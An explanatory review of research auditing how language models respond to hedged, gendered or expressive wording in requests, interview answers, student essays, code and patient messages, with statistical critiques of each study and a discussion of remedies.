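Fadaei and colleagues reviewed transcripts but didn't score them with a word list, so their experiment can't show how closely such scores match readers' judgments. Participants' explanations suggest that the match would be partial. A word list could pick up "sweetie" and "aww", which appeared in chats with feminine instructions, but it would miss the short, blunt replies that some participants perceived as masculine unless the audit also measured length.

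Agreement between the list scores and the readers' ratings wouldn't necessarily show that either had measured style. Lists learned from social media tend to count sports vocabulary as masculine, and these readers did much the same, so the scores and ratings could match because both depend on the topic. An auditor with the transcripts should compare them within each topic.

Single chats would also be too short for a fair test of a word list. The researchers limited messages to 200 characters, and a typical chat contained five messages from the model, or fewer than 200 words. Averages over many chats would be a much fairer test, and the experiment has more than 700 conversations for each instruction.

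## Auditing how models respond to differently worded text

A chatbot may answer some users better than others because of how they phrase their requests. Auditors can test for this with matched rewrites. Researchers have done so with job interview answers, patient messages and requests for workplace documents, and have used related designs for essay feedback and computer code.

### The matched-rewrite design

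A careful audit with matched rewrites goes roughly like this:

1. Collect real requests of the kind that users send.
2. Write two versions of each request, changing the markers but not the task.
3. Ask people who don't know the purpose of the audit whether both versions request the same thing and sound like something a user would write.
4. Send each version to the model several times, in separate conversations.
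5. For each request, subtract the average result for one version from the average for the other, then average these differences over all the requests.
6. Check whether something simpler than gendered style, such as the length of the request, could explain the result.

Comparing replies in pairs makes the audit more precise. Replies to a request for a resignation letter and a request for a lunch invitation differ for many reasons unrelated to hedging, and subtraction within each pair removes most of them. If replies have a standard deviation of *s*, and the replies to two versions of a request have a correlation of *r*, then:

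standard deviation of the differences = *s* × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

If reply lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words and *r* is 0.8, the differences have a standard deviation of about 63 words, and 200 pairs give a margin of error of about 9 words. The margin would be about 20 words with 200 requests in one style and 200 unrelated requests in the other.

Checking that a rewording keeps the same meaning can be hard, because some hedges express real doubt. If a user writes "I think my train leaves at six", a good assistant might suggest checking the timetable. That would be unnecessary after "My train leaves at six", so the replies should differ. Changing "Write a letter" to "Could you write a letter?" is safer, since the user wants a letter either way.

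Auditors also need to test for mirroring, where a model copies the style of the request. A chatty request may get a chatty reply because the model matches its tone, without any link to gender. Mirroring can still do harm. An employer who reads a cover letter never sees the request, so the applicant gains nothing from a letter that matches the request's tone.

### Requests for workplace documents

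The two visa requests come from an experiment in which Van Koevering and Field used 427 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of these, 200 asked for emails, 200 for job applications or cover letters, and 27 for resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two styles. For the women-associated version, they told it to add hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives, polite forms and pronouns, and to use "we" instead of direct demands. For the men-associated version, they told it to use short, assertive statements with fewer qualifiers, more numbers and more words like "the". Because so many features changed together, the experiment can't show which of them affected the replies.

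The evidence for some of these features is weak. Van Koevering and Field cite two studies of films, *Birds of Prey* and *North Country*, for the claim that women use tag questions about twice as often as men. Screenwriters write film dialogue, and it may be quite unlike how women write to a chatbot. Van Koevering and Field also describe "I" and "my" as more typical of men, but their instructions for the women-associated version call for more uses of "I".

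Three annotators compared 60 of the rewrites with the original requests, and a majority judged that 57 kept the same task. Some published examples are less closely matched than this suggests. In one, a student wants help with an email to a professor about a homework grade. The men-associated version begins "I need to email my professor", while the women-associated one asks the chatbot to "guide me on how to write an email" and calls the problem a "slight issue". A model that replied to the second version with advice instead of a finished email would be doing what the user asked.

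Another request is for a sailing instructor's cover letter. The original doesn't mention the instructor's gender, but the women-associated version refers to "her passion for the water". GPT-4 had been told to use more pronouns, including "she" and "her", so some pairs may differ in explicit gender as well as style.

Annotators also rated the women-associated versions as less realistic, giving them an average of 3.35 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.33 for the men-associated versions and 4.37 for real requests. About 5% of the sentences in WildChat contained a hedge, and 0.7% contained a tag question, while the women-associated email requests had an average of nine hedges each. A model might respond differently to such unusual text even if an occasional "maybe" would not affect its response.

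### Plainer replies, but not reliably shorter ones

Van Koevering and Field sent the requests to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model. In emails and job applications, the models generally used shorter words and wrote more readable text in reply to the women-associated versions. The results for resignation letters were weaker, as expected with only 27 requests.

The researchers' results table doesn't support the statement in their abstract that the replies were also shorter across all three kinds of document and all four models. Of the 12 combinations of model and document type, only GPT-4's emails showed a clear difference in word count. When the researchers repeated the experiment with names added to the requests, GPT-4's emails averaged about 201 words for the women-associated versions and 212 for the men-associated ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

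The differences in readability were more consistent, but small. In the repeat experiment, GPT-4's job applications had an average US school grade level of 13.3 for women-associated requests and 13.7 for men-associated ones. The standard formula for grade level is:

grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A gap of about 0.45 grades is therefore equivalent to roughly one extra word per sentence. Average word length differed by about 0.14 letters.

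GPT-4's replies to the women-associated versions were also less formal, scoring 60.2 against 63.1 for emails and 66.0 against 67.7 for job applications. Text scores as more formal when it has more nouns and fewer verbs. The researchers also report a difference for resignation letters, but a test in their appendix that ignores the pairing shows no clear difference. The replies did not differ in politeness for any kind of document, even though the women-associated requests were far more polite.

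Plainer writing isn't necessarily worse, and many people would prefer an email that is easier to read. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of its own job applications and resignation letters. It judged the writer of the men-associated document more competent in 25 pairs and the writer of the women-associated one more competent in 11, with 67 ties and two unusable answers. This is slight evidence of a disadvantage. Ratings from recruiters would be much more useful.

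Part of the formality gap may come from text outside the requested document. In one published pair, the reply to the direct request starts with the email's subject line. The other request begins "Let's compose an email together", and its reply starts with a friendly offer of help before giving a draft. The measurements seem to include such introductions, which users would delete before sending the email.

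### Does the model just copy the user's style?

In the first of two tests for mirroring in GPT-4, Van Koevering and Field checked how well each property of a request, such as its readability, predicted the same property of the reply. The strongest link explained 34% of the variation and most explained far less, so they concluded that mirroring could not account for the differences.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a difference between two groups of replies may itself explain very little of the variation. With groups of equal size:

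share of variation explained = *d*² ÷ (*d*² + 4)

A difference of *d* = 0.3 explains only about 2% of the variation in the formality of emails, while the formality of the request explained 8%, so mirroring could easily be strong enough to produce a difference of *d* = 0.3. A better test would include both the request's formality and its version (women- or men-associated) in the same regression and check whether the version still mattered.

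The length of the requests could also explain GPT-4's shorter emails. Longer requests tended to get shorter replies, with a correlation of −0.26 for emails and −0.43 for job applications. In the published examples, the women-associated version is always longer.

The other test found that some specific features carried over into the replies. Emails written for women-associated requests averaged 1.5 hedges, compared with 1.0 for men-associated requests, and job applications contained about twice as many words such as "we". The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, here the copied features. Copying explained only part of the differences, and only for a few measures. This is better evidence that something else is involved, but the analysis covered only four features, so any differences that arose because GPT-4 copied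 others, such as a chatty tone or simple sentences, would count as unexplained.

### Names and the claim of a shared mechanism

To compare wording with an explicit sign of gender, Van Koevering and Field added "Sign off as" and a common American first name to each request. Each style appeared with both women's and men's names. If GPT-4 wrote more plainly because hedges suggested that the user was a woman, a woman's name should have had a similar effect. The names had no clear effect on any measure. The effects of style on readability and word length appeared again in emails and job applications.

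This is evidence that GPT-4 wasn't reacting to a guess about gender, but it isn't conclusive, because the model may have treated the name simply as text to put at the end of the document.

Van Koevering and Field nevertheless suggest that names and style have "shared underlying mechanisms". They base this on the internal activity of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that processes text in 28 layers. For each layer, they trained simple classifiers called probes to identify either the style of a request or the gender of the name. Both kinds of probe were most accurate at layer 5, at 98.8% for style and 71.7% for names.

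Information about two things can be in the same layer without being connected. Each layer of this model represents a piece of text with 3,072 numbers, enough to hold a lot of unrelated information. The researchers conclude that style and name gender occupy "largely orthogonal subspaces", meaning that changing one would barely affect the other. This points more to separate mechanisms than to a shared one.

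They infer this separation from how little the names and styles affected each other, but it would be easy to measure. A probe gives each of the 3,072 numbers a weight, and these weights define a direction. Researchers could compare the directions for style and for names using the cosine measure that BOLD applies to words. A value near 1 would mean that the model represents feminine style and women's names in much the same way, and a value near 0 would mean that the two are unrelated. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. A more practical test would be to train a probe on names alone and see whether it labels hedged requests without names as female.

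### Hedged answers in job interviews

Hedging may matter more when a model judges the person who wrote the text. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested this with 100 interview questions for software engineers, each with a hedged and a confident answer. They generated the variations with GPT-4o and checked them by hand. In each simulated interview, a model scored the answers to ten randomly chosen questions on a scale of 1 to 5, then decided whether the candidate should advance. They ran 20 interviews in each style with each of seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and Command R+.

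All seven models scored hedged answers lower than confident ones. Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident ones 3.28, on a scale where 3 means the candidate meets the requirements. The hedged average was about 20% lower than the confident average. The abstract's figure of 25.6% comes from dividing the gap by the hedged average instead. The gap ranged from about 0.4 points for a small DeepSeek model to 1.3 for Llama 3.3 70B.

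Some of the gap probably comes from the content of the answers. When asked about balancing several projects, the hedged candidate says, "I try to prioritize tasks based on urgency and impact", and the confident one mentions using task management tools. An interviewer could reasonably prefer the more specific answer. Other pairs are much closer in content, such as "I think one of my strengths is problem-solving" and "My greatest strength is problem-solving", which differ mainly in confidence, though the sentences that follow them also differ a little.

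The researchers link hedging to gender through an earlier study of job interviews, in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men 20.3. A hedged answer in the experiment can contain far more than that. The one about problem-solving has one clear hedge in 18 words, or about 56 per 1,000. If scores fell in proportion to the number of hedges, and this answer were typical, the average difference between women and men would be:

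0.67 × (22.1 − 20.3) ÷ 56 ≈ 0.02 points

This is a rough estimate, and the penalty may not be proportional to the number of hedges. A few early hedges could account for most of the 0.67-point loss. As with hedged requests to a chatbot, a candidate who hedges a lot would lose far more than the average gap.

Kharchenko and colleagues also removed words such as "the" from the answers, which some people omit when English isn't their first language. Four of the seven models scored these answers differently from the originals, so features of style other than hedging can also affect the scores.

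### Feedback on student essays

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) used a similar design in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, but changed words with lexical gender instead of markers. They took 600 student essays that mentioned women or men and swapped the gendered words. For example, "All he cares about is Seagoing Cowboys" became "All she cares about is Seagoing Cowgirls". Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then wrote feedback on both versions.

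The researchers converted each piece of feedback into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distance between the lists. Changing masculine words to feminine ones shifted the feedback of all six models, with effect sizes between 0.26 and 0.29. Changing feminine words to masculine ones had no clear effect. The researchers also resubmitted 300 unchanged essays, and the differences in feedback were negligible. More audits should include this check, because it shows how much replies vary by chance.

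In another experiment, the researchers left the essays unchanged but told the models that the student was John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school or Alex at a mixed school. Feedback for John and Emily differed clearly with GPT-5 mini (0.20), GPT-4o mini (0.62) and Llama 3 8B (1.19), but not with the other three models.

The distance between two pieces of feedback doesn't show which is better, and some of the difference may be harmless. For example, feedback that repeats "Emily" or "cowgirls" from the input will differ from feedback that repeats "John" or "cowboys". But this repetition can't easily explain why swapping the words had an effect in only one direction.

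Du and colleagues also compared the tone of a small selection of the feedback. They report that GPT-4o mini gave John more suggestions that left the choice to him ("you could") and gave Emily more instructions. The rates of supportive expressions were close, at 28.0 per 100 words for John and 27.1 for Emily, with Alex lowest at 25.5. The selection came from groups of feedback that already differed clearly, so it probably exaggerates the typical difference.

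The swapped words refer to people in the essays, and the rest of the text stayed the same, so none of this concerns how women and men write. A model could change its feedback in response to "she" and still treat hedged and confident essays alike.

### Code by women and men

Most audits of this kind use artificial rewrites, but Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, also collected real requests. They compared programming requests from 13 women and 15 men. The women used more pronouns and more hedges, mainly words like "could", and their most common two-word phrase was "can you". Requests from both groups were often indirect. A neural model trained on the requests guessed gender correctly for about 62% of a separate set, compared with 58% for always guessing "male". With only 28 people, a few unusual writers could strongly affect these results.

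In the second study by Janzen and colleagues, 59 people used a language model of their choice to write a program that checks passwords and to fix one that checks hashtags. Women's code passed the tests 38.5% of the time and men's 43.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Eleven models then reviewed each program, approving women's code in 70.6% of reviews and men's in 62.9%. The researchers interpret this as a bias in favour of women.

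The evidence is weaker than the number of reviews suggests. There were 1,067 reviews but only 97 programs, and 11 reviews of one program are not independent, because a clear mistake will put off several reviewers at once. If *m* is the number of reviews per program and *ρ* is the correlation between reviews of the same program, the margin of error grows by a factor of:

√(1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

If all the reviews were independent, the 7.7-point gap would have a margin of error of about 5.8 points. With a correlation of 0.2, the margin would be 10 points, and the gap could be due to chance. Any correlation above about 0.08 would make the result inconclusive. Some participants also contributed two programs, which adds to the uncertainty.

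One of the paper's tables lists 39 programs by women and 58 by men, but another reverses these numbers. The first table must be right if every program had 11 reviews, because the researchers report 429 reviews (39 × 11) for programs by women and 638 (58 × 11) for programs by men.

The reviewing models were also given only the code, without the author's name, gender or original request, so they could not have favoured women's code on the basis of who wrote it. They may have responded to something in the programs themselves, since women's code was slightly less complex and scored slightly higher for maintainability, though neither difference was clear. The reviews were not very strict either, as at least 32% of those of women's code and 20% of those of men's approved programs that had failed the tests.

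The third study used artificial requests for five short programs. The masculine version asked for a solution with qualities such as "robust" and "decisive". The feminine version used words such as "readable" and "well-documented", included "Could you please", and asked for comments in the code. Between 54% and 57% of the programs passed the tests, whatever the wording. The feminine version produced longer programs with higher maintainability scores, but a model that adds comments on request is following instructions. The two versions asked for different things, so they are not properly matched rewrites.

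### Uncertain and expressive patients

Medical advice is a useful test because researchers can compare a model's answers with doctors'. A group at MIT has published three studies of how wording affects such advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) found that medically irrelevant changes to patients' messages made models less accurate and led them to recommend less care. The effects differed between female and male patients, and also by the gender the models inferred.

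Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, also compared models with people. They made some messages sound uncertain with words such as "maybe" and "kind of", made others more expressive with words such as "wow" and "really", and changed or removed the patient's gender. GPT-4 and three other models changed their recommendations more often than the people did, who were 36 medical students rather than experienced doctors.

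*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, instead of students. The physicians and five models made three yes-or-no decisions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original text.

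The changes in wording were fairly subtle. In one message about arm pain after sneezing, "Should I be worried?!" became "I'm not sure if I should be worried?" The expressive version of the same message, "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?", is less natural. The researchers changed the tone only in messages to doctors, but they changed gender in other medical texts as well.

A rewrite could accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers repeated their analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the two tone changes and the two gender changes.

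| Physicians or model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 |

Some effects of tone alone were larger than these averages. When the tone of the messages became uncertain, GPT-4o's accuracy in judging whether the patient needed to see a clinician fell from 96.0% to 86.6%.

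Selecting cases this way favours the physicians in this comparison, because it removes those in which their own majority changed. It is still a sensible way to test the models, because their answers played no part in the selection. However, Gourabathina and colleagues note that the same yes-or-no advice doesn't prove that two messages are medically equivalent. A patient who becomes "a little" unsure about a symptom might still need the appointment, but less urgently.

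These results show that uncertain and expressive wording can make medical advice less accurate, but not that women get worse advice. The researchers did not measure how often female and male patients write this way, and lower accuracy can mean recommending too much care as well as too little. Most differences in accuracy between cases that originally described women and those that described men were too small to be clear. The exception was MedGemma, which was less accurate for women on whether the patient needed to see a clinician. Its accuracy also changed the least overall, so a model can be stable when wording changes and still perform differently for women and men.

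### Comparing the results

The studies don't support a general rule that models respond worse to women-associated wording, because the direction of the difference depends on the task and some of the outcomes aren't clearly better or worse.

| Study | What differed | Main result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Koevering and Field | Several markers in requests for documents | Plainer, less formal replies to women-associated wording | Women-associated requests were less realistic |
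| Kharchenko and colleagues | Hedges in interview answers | Hedged answers scored 0.67 points lower out of 5 | Some answers also differed in content |
| Du and colleagues | Gendered words in essays, or details about the student | Feedback changed | No test of writing style or of the feedback's quality |
| Janzen and colleagues | Gender of the people who produced the code | Similar correctness, with more approvals for women | Repeated reviews of only 97 programs |
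| Gourabathina and colleagues | Patients' tone and gender | Less accurate advice | No data on how women and men write to doctors |

The evidence of a disadvantage is strongest for hedging, which lowered interview scores with seven models and made GPT-4o's medical advice less accurate. Hedging may matter most when a model has to decide how far to trust what someone has written, as with an interview answer or a description of symptoms. A request for a short program mostly does not require that judgement.

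Many of the models tested are now old. Van Koevering and Field used GPT-4 and three smaller models, and even the 2026 medical study used GPT-4o and open models of a similar generation. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro are among the newest models in these studies, but none of the studies tested them on hedged interview answers or medical messages. The three MIT studies partly replicate one another, since they found that wording affected medical advice across different sets of models.

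Repeating the workplace experiment with current models would be inexpensive and could fix several problems. Researchers could add one kind of marker at a time, use about as many hedges as real users do, and discard any pair in which one version sounds less natural than the other.

### Remedies

One option is to tell users to write more directly. Van Koevering and Field object that this puts the burden on the people the model treats worse, and may force them into a style that feels unnatural. They point out that even an automatic rewriting tool would cost users extra if they pay by the amount of text, so people who use women-associated wording would be charged more.

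A company could instead standardise every request before the model answers it. In a request for a cover letter, little is lost if "Could you possibly help us out by drafting" becomes "Draft". In a medical message, changing "I think the rash started on Monday" to "The rash started on Monday" would hide the patient's uncertainty, which the doctor should know about. Rewriting also introduces mistakes. Annotators judged that 3 of GPT-4's 60 rewrites had changed the task, and at that rate a service with a million requests a day would change the task in about 50,000 of them.

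Telling the model to ignore hedging helps a little. When Kharchenko and colleagues added this instruction to their interview prompts, the average gap between confident and hedged answers fell from 0.67 to 0.60 points. It fell to 0.52 when they also gave examples of equivalent answers and asked the models to explain their reasoning. But with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, this fuller prompt made the gap larger than it was with the original prompts.

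Further training reduced the gap more. The researchers report a fall of 66%, to 0.23 points, but they could train only five of the seven models, and these did not include Llama 3.3 70B, which had the largest gap. Those five started with an average gap of 0.55 points, so their gap fell by about 59%.

The training also had a potentially serious flaw. It rewarded models for giving the hedged and confident versions similar scores and similar internal representations, and slightly penalised high scores, but it did not reward them for telling good answers from bad ones. A model that gave every candidate the same low score would show no gap between the two versions, but it would be useless for hiring.

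Van Koevering and Field tried to change the behaviour of Llama 3.2 3B by adding the direction that separated women-associated from men-associated style to the model's internal activity while it wrote. A moderate push towards the women-associated style produced more hedges, while a moderate push towards the men-associated style damaged the formatting. Stronger pushes towards either style produced nonsense, such as "you" repeated many times. The method helps to show how the model represents style, but it is far from a practical remedy.

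Removing names and pronouns from requests would not stop a model from reacting to writing style. It might reduce differences like the one Du and colleagues found when they named the student, but their word swaps within essays show that other gendered words can matter too.

For letters and emails, Van Koevering and Field prefer training models to write for the document's audience instead of copying the user's tone. The models already seemed to do this for politeness, since their output was about equally polite however polite the request was. A writing tool could do a simple version of this without training by asking who will read the document and adding the answer to the request, as in "The reader is a visa officer who expects a formal letter". An auditor could then check whether this narrows the gap between the two versions.

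In hiring and medicine, a remedy must also preserve the model's judgement. To check this, an auditor could add confident wrong answers and hedged correct answers to the interview test. A model that has learned to ignore hedging should score the correct answers higher, but one that has only learned to give everyone similar scores will not.
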